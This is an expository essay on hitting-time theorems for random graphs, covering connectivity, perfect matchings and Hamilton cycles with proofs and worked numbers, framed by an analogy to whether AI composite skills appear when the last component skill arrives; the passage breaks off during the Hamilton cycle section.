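# Hitting-time theorems in random graphs, and whether AI capabilities arrive with their last missing skill

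## The random graph process and what a hitting-time theorem says

One of the best-known results in random graph theory is about a network that starts with many points and no links, then gains links one at a time between randomly chosen pairs. The network almost always becomes a single piece at the very step that gives the last unlinked point its first link. Mathematicians call this kind of result a hitting-time theorem. By analogy, an AI ability that draws on many separate skills might appear all at once, when a system picks up the last skill it lacked.

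The question of how many random links it takes to connect a whole network is as old as the field. Erdős and Rényi (1959) answered it to within a narrow margin in *On random graphs I*. In a longer paper the following year, *On the evolution of random graphs* (1960), they followed the network through its whole growth. According to a footnote in the 1960 paper, Erdős and Hassler Whitney had a partial answer in 1939 but never published it.

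### Graphs, and an example on six vertices

A graph is a finite set of points, called vertices, together with a set of pairs of vertices, called edges. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges at it. A vertex of degree 0 is isolated, and the minimum degree of a graph is the smallest degree among its vertices. A graph is connected if there is a path of edges between every two vertices.

A perfect matching is a set of edges that covers every vertex exactly once, so it can exist only when the number of vertices is even. A Hamilton cycle is a closed route along edges that visits every vertex exactly once.

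We start with six vertices, A to F, and add the edges AB, BC, CD, DE and BD in that order. Vertices A to E are now connected, and F has no edges. If the sixth edge is EF, it connects the whole graph and also completes a perfect matching, AB, CD and EF. There is still no Hamilton cycle, because the cycle would have to enter and leave each vertex by different edges, and A and F have only one edge each. If the seventh edge is AF, it gives both vertices a second edge, and A–B–C–D–E–F–A is a Hamilton cycle.

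If the edges instead arrive in the order AB, BC, CA, DE, EF, FD, they form two separate triangles. Every vertex has degree 2, so checking the vertices one by one would reveal no problem, but the graph is disconnected and has no Hamilton cycle. It also has no perfect matching, because pairing off the three vertices of a triangle always leaves one over.

A local obstacle is a defect visible at one vertex, such as having no edge, that rules out the property of interest. A global property is a property of the whole graph, such as being connected, that adding edges cannot destroy. In the first run, the global properties appeared as soon as the local obstacles were gone, but this did not happen in the second.

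### The process and its snapshots

The random graph process starts with $n$ vertices and no edges, then adds edges one at a time in uniformly random order until all $N=n(n-1)/2$ possible edges are present. Six vertices have 15 possible edges, which can be added in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, equally likely orders. The host graph is the fixed graph whose edges the process adds. In the classical theorems it is the complete graph, in which every pair of vertices has an edge.

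The graph after $m$ edges have been added is a random graph, written $G(n,m)$. Every graph with exactly $m$ edges is equally likely to result. As Krivelevich (2015) explains in *Long paths and Hamiltonicity in random graphs*, this is because each such graph comes from the same number of orders, $m!\,(N-m)!$, since its own $m$ edges can come in any order and so can the other $N-m$.

A related model, $G(n,p)$, includes each possible edge independently with probability $p$. Markbreit (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, credits it to Edgar Gilbert in 1959. The number of edges in $G(n,p)$ varies around $pN$, but given that it equals $m$, the graph has the same distribution as $G(n,m)$. Most calculations use $G(n,p)$, where independence lets us multiply probabilities, and then carry over to $G(n,m)$ with $p=m/N$.

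The hitting time of a property is the number of edges present when the process first has that property. It is not defined in either model, because neither has a history. In the first run above, the hitting time is 6 for connectivity and 7 for a Hamilton cycle. In the run with two triangles, the last isolated vertex disappears at step 5, the minimum degree reaches 2 at step 6, and the graph becomes connected at step 7, whichever edge is added.

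An event happens with high probability if its probability tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The theorems are about that limit, and a graph with six vertices is far from it. About one run in thirty on six vertices begins with three edges that share no vertex, so no vertex is isolated but the graph is still in three pieces.

### One direction is certain

A connected graph on two or more vertices has no isolated vertex. Write $\tau_1$ for the hitting time of minimum degree 1 and $\tau_{\text{conn}}$ for that of connectivity. Then

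$$\tau_1 \le \tau_{\text{conn}}$$

in every run of the process, however unlucky the order. No probability enters. The same goes for perfect matchings, which need an edge at every vertex, and for Hamilton cycles, which need two.

The other direction is harder to prove. A hitting-time theorem shows that, with high probability, the global property appears at the step that removes the last local obstacle. For connectivity, Béla Bollobás and Andrew Thomason proved that $\tau_{\text{conn}}=\tau_1$ with high probability. *Connectivity*, a textbook chapter by Frieze and Karoński (2023), describes this result as the precursor to several similar ones. Bollobás and Thomason also proved the counterpart for perfect matchings, which *The hitting time of clique factors* (Heckel, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) dates to 1985. Bollobás and, independently, Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi proved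 the version for Hamilton cycles.

| Global property | Local obstacle | Minimum degree that removes it | Typical number of edges at that step | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | a vertex with no edge | 1 | about $\tfrac12 n\ln n$ | Bollobás and Thomason |
| Perfect matching ($n$ even) | a vertex with no edge | 1 | about $\tfrac12 n\ln n$ | Bollobás and Thomason |
| Hamilton cycle | a vertex with fewer than two edges | 2 | about $\tfrac12 n(\ln n+\ln\ln n)$ | Bollobás; Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi |

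On a million vertices, these typical values are about 6.9 million edges for connectivity and perfect matchings, and 8.2 million for Hamilton cycles. Hamilton cycles take longer because, late in the process, vertices with exactly one edge outnumber isolated vertices by a factor of about $\ln n$, so they take longer to disappear. Connectivity and perfect matchings share the same local obstacle, an isolated vertex, so when $n$ is even a single edge usually produces both, as EF did on six vertices.

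Connectivity generalizes to $k$-connectivity. A graph is $k$-connected if it has more than $k$ vertices and stays connected after the removal of any $k-1$ of them. Bollobás and Thomason proved that, for every fixed $k$, the edge that raises the minimum degree to $k$ also makes the graph $k$-connected, with high probability. *Minimum degree k and k-connectedness usually arrive together* (2024) extends this from the complete graph to other host graphs under suitable conditions. Gacitúa Fuentes, Kiwi and Pavez-Signé (2026) point out in *Graphon hitting times* that some condition on the host is necessary. They describe the properties that behave like connectivity as those "whose only obstructions are local". Having only local obstructions is a substantial assumption about a structure.

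### Threshold, window and hitting time

People often summarize this by saying that random graphs become connected "suddenly". That can mean at least three things, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that connectivity has a threshold. A function $p^*(n)$ is a threshold for a property if the probability that $G(n,p)$ has it tends to 0 when $p/p^*\to 0$ and to 1 when $p/p^*\to\infty$. Bollobás and Thomason proved that every non-trivial property that is preserved when edges are added has a threshold, and *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures* (Perkins, 2024) gives a proof of a few lines. If $G(n,p)$ has the property with probability 1/10, then 44 independent copies all lack it with probability $0.9^{44}$, just under 1%. The union of these copies contains each edge with probability at most $44p$, and it can lack the property only if all 44 copies do. So 44 times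 the edge density is always enough to go from a 10% chance to a 99% chance, even for properties that appear gradually.

A sharp threshold is a stronger condition, requiring the change to take place between $(1-\varepsilon)p^*$ and $(1+\varepsilon)p^*$ for every fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Connectivity has a sharp threshold at $p^*=\ln n/n$. The threshold for containing a triangle, $1/n$, is not sharp, because the probability climbs gradually as $p$ increases through constant multiples of $1/n$. Perkins's rule of thumb is to expect a sharp threshold unless the property depends essentially on a few edges or on the presence of some small substructure.

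Finer still is a limiting probability inside the critical window, the range of edge counts over which the probability is neither close to 0 nor close to 1. Erdős and Rényi found it for connectivity in 1959. With $m=\tfrac12 n\ln n+cn$ edges,

$$P(G(n,m)\text{ is connected})\to e^{-e^{-2c}}.$$

On a million vertices, the formula gives a probability of connectivity below 0.1% at 5.9 million edges, 37% at 6.9 million and 87% at 7.9 million. The window is a couple of million edges wide. That is narrow compared with the 6.9 million edges before its centre, but anyone watching a single run would still have only a rough idea of when to expect connectivity.

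Equality of two hitting times is a different sort of statement because it doesn't specify a number of edges. The last isolated vertex may get its first edge when the graph has 6.5 million edges in one run and 8 million in another, but with probability tending to 1, that same edge makes the graph connected. *Building graphs with high minimum degree on a budget* (2024) calls this type of result "the strongest possible one can hope for" about the emergence of such a property.

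The hitting-time theorem implies the weaker statements once we know when the last isolated vertex disappears. The snapshot at $m$ edges is connected exactly when $\tau_{\text{conn}}\le m$, and it has no isolated vertex exactly when $\tau_1\le m$. If the two hitting times agree with high probability, these two events have the same limiting probability. It is then enough to count isolated vertices, which is far easier than studying connectivity directly. At $\tfrac12 n\ln n+cn$ edges their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $e^{-2c}$, so there are none with probability close to $e^{-e^{-2c}}$, which is the window formula. Letting $c$ tend to $-\infty$ or $+\infty$ then gives the sharp threshold. Markbreit obtains the threshold as a corollary of the hitting-time theorem.

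The limiting probabilities in the window do not imply the hitting-time theorem. If connectivity lagged behind the disappearance of the last isolated vertex by about $\sqrt n$ edges in every run, the lag on a million vertices would be 1,000 edges, which would shift $c$ by 0.001. The shift would vanish as $n$ grew, so every limiting probability in the window would stay the same, but the hitting-time theorem would be false.

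Alon and Krivelevich (2018), in *Random graph's Hamiltonicity is strongly tied to its minimum degree*, draw the same comparison for Hamilton cycles, where the limiting probability at $p=(\ln n+\ln\ln n+c)/n$ is $e^{-e^{-c}}$ and the hitting-time theorem is again the stronger result. They also show that, for every choice of $p$, the probability of having no Hamilton cycle is $1+o(1)$ times the probability of having minimum degree below 2, where $o(1)$ tends to 0. This does not follow from the hitting-time theorem alone. It means that even when $p$ is so large that graphs without a Hamilton cycle are extremely rare, nearly all of those graphs have a vertex with fewer than two edges.

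In the survey *Large-scale structures in random graphs*, Böttcher (2017) noted that hitting-time results were rare, and that for some large structures even the known upper and lower bounds on the threshold did not match.

### The last-component claim

A composite skill is an ability that a system can use only if it has several other abilities, called component skills. The last-component claim is that an AI system gains a composite skill abruptly when it acquires the last missing component skill.

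In the analogy, a missing component skill corresponds to an isolated vertex, and the composite skill corresponds to connectivity. If the composite skill requires every component, it cannot arrive until all of them have arrived, just as a graph cannot be connected while it has an isolated vertex. But it might not arrive with the last component, because a system could have every component and still be unable to combine them, just as two separate triangles have no isolated vertex but do not form a connected graph. The graph theorems cannot settle whether this happens in AI.

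Whether the change is abrupt depends on the measure. Being connected is all-or-nothing, but just before the last isolated vertex gains its edge, the graph typically consists of that vertex and one piece containing the other $n-1$, a picture that Erdős and Rényi used in 1959. A graded measure, which tracks how close a graph or a system comes to the property or task, would barely change at the final step. For example, the share of vertices in the largest piece goes from $(n-1)/n$ to 1.

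Erdős and Rényi suggested in 1960 that their process could serve as a rather simplified model of growing railway, road or electricity networks, but warned that a realistic version would have to drop the assumption that all connections are equally likely. This warning applies at least as strongly to the assumption that an AI system picks up skills in random order.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the claim. Mathematical models show which assumptions produce an abrupt arrival and which produce a gradual one. In training experiments, researchers can supply a missing component and see whether the composite skill follows. They can also compare when composite skills and their components appear in language models. Finally, the history of deployed technology shows whether working products waited for one last missing part.

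## Proof for connectivity: the last isolated vertex

Of the hitting-time theorems, the one for connectivity has the shortest proof. Late in the process, a graph might still be disconnected because it has isolated vertices or because it has separate pieces with two or more vertices. The proof shows that isolated vertices are so much more common than other small pieces that the last piece to join the rest of the graph is almost always an isolated vertex.

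We work in $G(n,p)$ with $p=(\ln n+c)/n$ for fixed $c$. This graph has about $\tfrac12 n\ln n+\tfrac12 cn$ edges, so $c$ here is twice the $c$ in the window formula of the previous section, and $e^{-c}$ replaces $e^{-2c}$.

### Counting isolated vertices

A vertex has $n-1$ possible edges and is isolated if all of them are absent, which has probability $(1-p)^{n-1}$. If $X$ is the number of isolated vertices, then

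$$E[X]=n(1-p)^{n-1}\approx ne^{-pn}=e^{-c}.$$

The approximation replaces $\ln(1-p)$ by $-p$. This changes the exponent by an amount of order $(\ln n)^2/n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows.

At $c=0$ there are about $\tfrac12 n\ln n$ edges and, on average, one isolated vertex. Filmus (2019) gets the same edge count from the coupon collector problem in the lecture notes *Random Graphs (2017)*. A collector who draws one of $n$ kinds of coupon at random each time needs about $n\ln n$ draws to see every kind. If the vertices are the coupons, each edge amounts to two draws because it has two ends, so half as many edges are enough.

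We can't work out how often a graph has no isolated vertices just from knowing that the average number is one. The average would also be one if 1% of graphs had a hundred isolated vertices and the rest had none. To rule this out, we need to know how much one vertex being isolated changes the probability that another is.

The answer is very little. For two given vertices to be isolated, $2n-3$ edges must be absent: $n-1$ at each vertex, less one because the edge between them belongs to both. If the two events were independent, the exponent would be $2n-2$, so the true probability is larger by a factor of $1/(1-p)$. At $c=0$ this factor is 1.007 on 1,000 vertices and 1.000014 on a million. For $\ell$ vertices, the overlap is $\ell(\ell-1)/2$ edges, and the expected number of groups of $\ell$ isolated vertices is

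$$E\left[\binom X\ell\right]=\binom n\ell(1-p)^{\ell(n-1)-\ell(\ell-1)/2}\to\frac{e^{-c\ell}}{\ell!}.$$

The inclusion–exclusion formula turns these averages into a probability:

$$P(X=0)=1-E[X]+E\left[\binom X2\right]-E\left[\binom X3\right]+\cdots$$

Stopping the sum early gives a value that is alternately too high and too low, so $P(X=0)$ always lies between two consecutive partial sums. We can therefore take the limit term by term. With $\lambda=e^{-c}$, the limit is $1-\lambda+\lambda^2/2!-\lambda^3/3!+\cdots=e^{-\lambda}$, so

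$$P(\text{no isolated vertex})\to e^{-e^{-c}}.$$

A similar calculation gives $P(X=j)\to\lambda^je^{-\lambda}/j!$ for every $j$. This is the Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, which typically describes the number of successes in many nearly independent trials, each unlikely to succeed. At $c=0$ the limiting probabilities are 37% for no isolated vertex, 37% for one, 18% for two and 8% for three or more.

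The approximation is already good for graphs of moderate size. *Threshold and hitting time for high-order connectedness in random hypergraphs* (Cooley, Kang and Koch, 2016) uses the Chen–Stein method to bound its error for hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two vertices. For ordinary graphs, the method involves deleting all the edges of one vertex. This isolates another vertex only if that vertex was a neighbour with no other edge. The expected number of such neighbours is about $e^{-c}(\ln n)/n$, so forcing one vertex to be isolated hardly changes the count of the others. At $c=0$, the error in any probability concerning $X$ is at most about $(1+\ln n)/n$, or 0.8 percentage points for 1,000 vertices.

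### Ruling out other small pieces

The components of a graph are its separate pieces. If a graph is disconnected, its smallest component has at most $n/2$ vertices. We have dealt with components of size 1, so we still need to show that components of size 2 to $n/2$ are unlikely.

We need the expected number of two-vertex components to tend to 0. Such a component has no edge to the rest of the graph, and it must also have an edge between its two vertices, which has probability only $p$. Without this second condition, the expected number does not tend to 0. Filmus (2019), in *Random Graphs*, calculates that for fixed $k$ the expected number of sets of $k$ vertices with no edge to the rest of the graph is about $e^{-ck}/k!$, which is one half for $k=2$ and $c=0$. Nearly all of these pairs are two isolated vertices, which we have already counted.

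There are $\binom n2$ pairs. A pair forms a component if its own edge is present and the $2(n-2)$ possible edges to other vertices are absent, so the expected number of two-vertex components is

$$\binom n2p(1-p)^{2(n-2)}\approx\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln n}{n}\cdot\frac{e^{-2c}}{n^2}=\frac{\ln n}{2n}e^{-2c}.$$

This tends to 0, while the expected number of isolated vertices stays at $e^{-c}$. With a second vertex, about $n$ more edges must be absent, which multiplies the probability by about $1/n$. The $n$ choices for the second vertex cancel that factor, but the edge between the two vertices must be present, which contributes a further factor of $(\ln n)/n$.

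For larger components we use spanning trees. A component with $k$ vertices contains a spanning tree, which is a set of $k-1$ edges that connects all its vertices without forming a cycle. By a formula of Arthur Cayley, there are $k^{k-2}$ possible trees on $k$ labelled vertices: 3 on three vertices, 16 on four, 125 on five. If $C_k$ is the number of components of size $k$, then

$$E[C_k]\le\binom nk k^{k-2}p^{k-1}(1-p)^{k(n-k)}.$$

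The factors are the number of ways to choose the $k$ vertices, the number of possible trees on them, the probability that the tree's edges are present, and the probability that no edge leaves the set. For fixed $k$ the right-hand side is about $\frac{k^{k-2}}{k!}e^{-ck}\left(\frac{\ln n}{n}\right)^{k-1}$, so each extra vertex multiplies it by a factor of order $(\ln n)/n$.

When $k$ is comparable to $n$, we need a bound that covers all sizes at once. Since $\binom nk\le(en/k)^k$, $1-p\le e^{-p}$ and $n-k\ge n/2$,

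$$E[C_k]\le\frac1{k^2p}\left(enp\,e^{-p(n-k)}\right)^k\le\frac{r^k}{k^2p},\qquad r=\frac{e(\ln n+c)e^{-c/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Because $r$ tends to 0, the sum over all $k\ge3$ is at most a geometric series whose total is of order $(\ln n)^2/\sqrt n$, which also tends to 0. The bound is very loose, but it is good enough for a statement about the limit. On a million vertices at $c=0$, the bound is 0.44, whereas the expected number of three-vertex components, the largest term in the sum, is about $10^{-10}$.

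So with high probability the graph consists of one large component and possibly some isolated vertices. The events "connected" and "no isolated vertex" differ only when there is a component of intermediate size, and the probability of that tends to 0. Therefore

$$P(G(n,p)\text{ is connected})\to e^{-e^{-c}}.$$

This part of the proof depends on the host graph being complete, because it assumes that every set of $k$ vertices has $k(n-k)$ possible edges to the rest. In other host graphs the number can be much smaller.

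### The numbers on 1,000 and 1,000,000 vertices

The table gives the expected counts in $G(n,p)$ at three points in the window, with the corresponding average number of edges.

| Vertices | $c$ | Edges | Expected isolated vertices | Expected two-vertex components | Limiting probability of connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2 | 2,451 | 7.3 | 0.13 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3,450 | 0.98 | 0.0034 | 37% |
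| 1,000 | 2 | 4,449 | 0.13 | 0.00008 | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | −2 | 5.91 million | 7.4 | 0.0003 | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 6.91 million | 1.0 | 0.000007 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 7.91 million | 0.14 | 0.0000001 | 87% |

The graph is very sparse at this stage. With 1,000 vertices, 3,450 edges are 0.7% of all possible edges, and with a million vertices, 6.91 million edges are about 0.0014%. The average vertex has about 7 edges in the smaller graph and 14 in the larger one, so the last isolated vertices are extreme cases.

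Two-vertex components are not negligible in the smaller graph at the start of the window. About one graph in eight has one at $c=-2$, but only about one in 300 does at $c=0$. Their expected number falls roughly as $e^{-2c}$, while the expected number of isolated vertices falls only as $e^{-c}$.

### From snapshots to the process

So far we have looked at the graph only at a single density. We could not detect a lag of $\sqrt n$ edges like the one in the previous section that way, so to prove the hitting-time theorem we have to follow one run as edges are added.

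Filmus does this by giving every possible edge an independent arrival time, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The edges then arrive in uniformly random order, so this is the random graph process with a clock attached. The graph at time $t$ is exactly $G(n,t)$, so all the calculations above still apply. We watch the process between the times

$$t_-=\frac{\ln n-\ln\ln n}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_+=\frac{\ln n+\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

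On a million vertices, this is roughly from 5.6 million to 8.2 million edges.

At $t_-$ the expected number of isolated vertices is about $\ln n$. With high probability there is at least one, because for any fixed $c$ and large $n$, $t_-$ comes before $(\ln n+c)/n$, and the chance of having no isolated vertex at that later time is close to $e^{-e^{-c}}$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing $c$ sufficiently negative. The expected number of two-vertex components is now about $(\ln n)^3/(2n)$, and the bound for larger small components is of order $(\ln n)^{7/2}/\sqrt n$. Both tend to 0, so with high probability the graph at $t_-$ is one large component plus a few isolated vertices.

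At $t_+$ the expected number of isolated vertices is about $1/\ln n$, which tends to 0, so with high probability every vertex has an edge by then.

The remaining danger is that two of the leftover vertices join each other. They would then no longer be isolated, but they might still be separate from everything else. The expected number of edges that arrive between $t_-$ and $t_+$ and join two vertices that were isolated at $t_-$ is

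$$\binom n2(1-t_-)^{2(n-2)}(t_+-t_-)\approx\frac{(\ln n)^2\ln\ln n}{n}.$$

This is about 0.09 on 1,000 vertices and 0.0005 on a million, and it tends to 0. So with high probability no such edge arrives. Each leftover vertex's first edge must then join it to the large component. The whole graph therefore becomes connected when the last leftover vertex gets its first edge, so $\tau_{\text{conn}}=\tau_1$ with high probability.

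Markbreit gives a version without a clock, using snapshots with a fixed number of edges. An event can be up to $6\sqrt m$ times as likely in $G(n,m)$ as in $G(n,p)$ with $p=m/N$, so the probability of a component of intermediate size in $G(n,p)$ must be much smaller than $1/\sqrt m$. The loose bound above is too weak for this. Markbreit treats sizes up to $n^{0.9}$ separately and gets a bound of order $n^{-0.6}$, which is small enough.

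These arguments prove the limit, but they are a poor guide to how often the theorem fails for a given number of vertices. With a million vertices, an isolated vertex remains at $t_+$ about 7% of the time, but the two hitting times can still agree later.

We can estimate the failure rate more directly. The two hitting times differ when the last piece to join the rest has more than one vertex, and such a piece is nearly always a pair. When $c$ increases by a small amount $dc$, each vertex of a pair gains an edge with probability about $dc$, so the pair joins the large component with probability about $2\,dc$. If we treat the numbers of pairs and isolated vertices as independent, the probability that a pair is the last to join is about

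$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\ln n}{2n}e^{-2c}\cdot2\cdot e^{-e^{-c}}\,dc=\frac{\ln n}{n}.$$

By this rough estimate, the theorem fails in about one run in 150 on 1,000 vertices and one in 70,000 on a million.

### Minimum degree k and k-connectivity

The same comparison works for $k$-connectivity. A vertex with fewer than $k$ edges is a local obstacle, because deleting its neighbours cuts it off from the rest of the graph. These vertices disappear later as $k$ increases. The expected number of vertices with exactly $k-1$ edges is about

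$$n\cdot\frac{(\ln n)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\,e^{-pn}.$$

To keep this near a constant, $pn$ must grow like $\ln n+(k-1)\ln\ln n$. Raising $k$ by one therefore takes about $\tfrac12n\ln\ln n$ more edges, or about 1.3 million for a graph with a million vertices.

Erdős and Rényi (1961), in *On the strength of connectedness of a random graph*, found the limiting probability. With $m=\tfrac12n\left(\ln n+(k-1)\ln\ln n+c\right)$ edges and $k$ fixed,

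$$P(\text{minimum degree at least }k)\to\exp\left(-\frac{e^{-c}}{(k-1)!}\right),$$

and the probability of $k$-connectivity has the same limit. So does the probability that the graph stays connected after the removal of any $k-1$ edges, instead of vertices.

The hitting-time theorem of Bollobás and Thomason is stronger, and it holds for every function $k=k(n)$ between 1 and $n-1$, as Poole (2015) notes in *On the strength of connectedness of a random hypergraph*. The case $k=n-1$ is trivial, since only the complete graph has minimum degree $n-1$ or is $(n-1)$-connected, so both hitting times are the final step of the process.

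Poole's theorem is for hypergraphs with fixed $k$, but its proof shows how the argument changes when $k$ is more than 1. Vertices of degree less than $k$ replace isolated vertices, and there are few of them just before the window. Instead of showing only that there is one large component, the proof must show that deleting any $k-1$ vertices leaves a component containing all but at most $\ln n$ of the others. There are about $n^{k-1}$ sets of vertices to delete, but the probability of failure for each is roughly $n^{-\ln\ln n}$, which is eventually smaller than any fixed power of $1/n$, so the probability that any set fails tends to 0.

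In a hypergraph, unlike in a graph, a vertex might have $k$ edges that all pass through one other vertex, so deleting that other vertex would isolate it. Poole had to show that this is unlikely when the last vertex of degree less than $k$ disappears. Cooley and colleagues then covered stricter kinds of connectivity, in which consecutive edges of a path must share several vertices. The last obstacle there is again the smallest one, a set of vertices that no edge contains.

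### Erdős and Rényi in 1959, Bollobás and Thomason in 1985

Erdős and Rényi already had two formulas, one of them recursive, for the exact number of connected graphs with a given number of vertices and edges. Neither was much help for large graphs, so they took a more direct approach. Their main lemma, which they called "rather surprising", is that with $\tfrac12n\ln n+cn$ edges, almost every graph consists of one connected piece and some isolated vertices. They proved this without counting spanning trees, by showing that typically the largest component misses at most $\ln\ln n$ vertices and no edge joins two of the missing ones.

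They used the lemma to derive the window formula and the Poisson distribution of the number of vertices outside the largest component. They also found the limiting distribution of the step at which the graph becomes connected, treating the graph just before that step as one isolated vertex and a connected component containing all the other vertices.

The hitting-time theorem for connectivity is very close to this calculation. By their Poisson result, the probability that the graph has this form at $\tfrac12n\ln n+cn$ edges is about $e^{-2c}e^{-e^{-2c}}$. The next edge then attaches the isolated vertex with probability about $2/n$, since $n-1$ of the roughly $n^2/2$ remaining edges would do so. A change of $dc$ in $c$ corresponds to $n\,dc$ steps, so summing over all steps gives

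$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}2e^{-2c}e^{-e^{-2c}}\,dc=1.$$

So with probability tending to 1, the edge that connects the graph is the one that attaches its last isolated vertex. Erdős and Rényi had everything needed for this sum, but they did not state the theorem.

This may explain why later writers credit different people. Filmus attributes the equality of the hitting times to Erdős and Rényi, while Poole attributes it to Bollobás and Thomason, as do Cooley and colleagues. *Minimum degree k and k-connectedness usually arrive together* also credits Bollobás and Thomason, but adds a "see also" for Erdős and Rényi.

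Bollobás (2001), in *Connectivity and Matchings*, mentions Gilbert's 1959 recurrence formulas for the probability that $G(n,p)$ is connected, and extensions by Stepanov and others to graphs whose edges have different probabilities. Ivchenko (1973), in *The Strength of Connectivity of a Random Graph*, studied how minimum degree relates to the strength of connectivity, and the distribution of the moment when a random graph first becomes $k$-connected.

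The theorem of Bollobás and Thomason followed in 1985. That year they also published tables for graphs of fairly small order. Bollobás (2011) reproduces some of these tables in *Random Graphs of Small Order* to show how good the limiting approximations are when $n$ is not very large.

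## Proofs for perfect matchings and Hamilton cycles

A connected graph can lack a perfect matching even when its number of vertices is even. In a star on four vertices, all three edges share the central vertex. A matching can use only one of them, so two outer vertices stay uncovered. Proving the theorem for perfect matchings therefore takes more than the proof for connectivity, and Hamilton cycles need a different method.

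### Two vertices that depend on the same neighbour

We call two vertices whose only edges lead to the same neighbour, together with that neighbour, a cherry. A matching can pair the neighbour with only one of the two, so a graph containing a cherry has no perfect matching. None of the cherry's vertices is isolated, so if cherries usually outlasted isolated vertices, the hitting-time theorem for perfect matchings would be false.

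We can count cherries in $G(n,p)$ with $p=(\ln n+c)/n$. There are $n$ choices for the shared neighbour and about $n^2/2$ for the pair. Two particular edges must be present and about $2n$ others absent, so the expected number is about

$$n\cdot\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot p^2(1-p)^{2n}\approx\frac{(\ln n)^2}{2n}e^{-2c}.$$

At $c=0$ the expected number of cherries is 0.024 on 1,000 vertices and 0.0001 on a million, while the expected number of isolated vertices is about 1 in both cases. Cherries are about $\ln n$ times as common as two-vertex components, which are the main obstacle besides isolated vertices in the proof for connectivity. A cherry is present when the last isolated vertex disappears in roughly $(\ln n)^2/n$ of runs, averaging over the time at which this happens. So the conclusion of the matching theorem should fail in about one run in 20 on 1,000 vertices and one in 5,000 on a million.

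Bollobás and Frieze (1983), in *On matchings and Hamiltonian cycles in random graphs*, worked out when cherries stop mattering. They considered a random graph with $m$ edges, conditioned on having no isolated vertex, and found that cherries are then the main obstacle to a perfect matching. With $m=\tfrac14n\ln n+\tfrac12n\ln\ln n+cn$ edges,

$$P(\text{perfect matching}\mid\text{no isolated vertex})\to\exp\left(-\tfrac18e^{-4c}\right).$$

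At $c=0$ the limit is 88%. For a million vertices, $c=0$ means about 4.8 million edges, roughly two million fewer than when the last isolated vertex typically disappears. An ordinary random graph with that many edges has about 70 isolated vertices, but only about one in five such graphs contains a cherry.

### Tutte's condition and the larger obstacles

In 1947, William Tutte identified every obstacle to a perfect matching. Suppose a graph has a perfect matching and we delete $r$ of its vertices. A remaining component with an odd number of vertices can't pair them all internally, so the matching must pair at least one of them with a deleted vertex. There can therefore be at most $r$ odd components. Tutte proved the converse, that a graph has a perfect matching if, for every $r$, deleting any $r$ vertices leaves at most $r$ odd components.

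Two separate triangles fail this test with nothing deleted. The star fails when we delete its centre, which leaves three single vertices. A cherry fails when we delete the shared neighbour, which leaves two single vertices and, when $n$ is even, at least one more odd component among the other $n-3$ vertices.

The calculation is simplest for bipartite graphs, in which the vertices form two sides of $n$ each and every edge runs between the sides. There a theorem of Philip Hall replaces Tutte's: a perfect matching exists unless some set of $s$ vertices on one side has fewer than $s$ neighbours on the other. In a smallest such set, there are exactly $s-1$ neighbours, and each has at least two edges into the set. (If one had a single edge, we could remove it together with the vertex at the other end and get a smaller set.) The expected number of these sets on a given side is at most

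$$\binom ns\binom n{s-1}\binom s2^{s-1}p^{2s-2}(1-p)^{s(n-s+1)},$$

which for fixed $s\ge2$ is of order $n\left((\ln n)^2/n\right)^s/(\ln n)^2$. Each additional vertex makes the obstacle rarer by a factor of order $(\ln n)^2/n$. Isolated vertices are the case $s=1$ and cherries the case $s=2$.

Erdős and Rényi settled the bipartite case in 1963, in terms of matrices, and the general case in 1966, in *On the existence of a factor of degree one of a connected random graph*. A factor of degree one is a perfect matching. They showed that a random graph with an even number $n$ of vertices has one with high probability once the number of edges exceeds $\tfrac12n\ln n$ by an amount that grows faster than $n$. They considered the general case much harder than the bipartite one, because Tutte's condition allows far more kinds of obstacle than Hall's.

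Their proof repeatedly narrows down what an obstacle could look like. If deleting $r$ vertices leaves at least $r+2$ odd components, picking one vertex from each gives $r+2$ vertices with no edges between them. Random graphs of this density have no very large sets of this kind, so $r$ is at most about $4n(\ln\ln n)/\ln n$. Two large disjoint vertex sets almost always have an edge between them, so one component must contain nearly all the remaining vertices. That leaves at least $r+1$ small odd components to rule out.

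Erdős and Rényi next show that there are unlikely to be $r+8$ or more edges between the $r$ deleted vertices and these small components. They also show that a small set of $k$ vertices almost always has at least $k$ edges leading out of it. The $r+1$ components therefore have at most $r+7$ vertices in total, so nearly all of them are single vertices.

The graph is connected with high probability, so each of the $r+1$ components has an edge to at least one of the $r$ deleted vertices. There are more components than deleted vertices, so two components have edges to the same deleted vertex. These two components have at most eight vertices between them and at most eight edges leading out. A cherry is the simplest example. The expected number of such arrangements is at most a power of $\ln n$ divided by $n$, which tends to 0. Larger obstacles are therefore also unlikely, however many vertices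 they involve, because each contains one of these small arrangements.

Erdős and Rényi proved this for snapshots. For the process, we also need to check that no obstacle forms while the last isolated vertices are getting their first edges. For cherries, we can start at $p=(\ln n-\ln\ln n)/n$, when the graph has about $\ln n$ isolated vertices and about $(\ln n)^2$ vertices of degree 1. The expected number of cherries at that point is about $(\ln n)^4/(2n)$. A new cherry forms only if an isolated vertex attaches to the neighbour of a degree-one vertex, and the expected number of such events is of order $(\ln n)^3/n$. Both expected numbers tend to 0. Bollobás and Thomason's 1985 hitting-time theorem covers all the obstacles at once.

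### When every vertex has two edges

The corresponding question for Hamilton cycles took longer to answer. In 1960 Erdős and Rényi asked how many random edges it takes to produce a path through every vertex. Lajos Pósa introduced the key technique in 1976, and Komlós and Szemerédi found the exact limiting probability of a Hamilton cycle in 1983.

When a Hamilton cycle appears depends on when the last vertex of degree 1 disappears. At $p=(\ln n+\ln\ln n+c)/n$, the expected number of isolated vertices is only about $e^{-c}/\ln n$. Vertices of degree 1 are about $\ln n$ times as common, because the one edge could lead to any of $n-1$ other vertices, each with probability about $(\ln n)/n$. Their expected number is therefore about $e^{-c}$. The extra $\ln\ln n$ in $p$ cancels that factor of $\ln n$.

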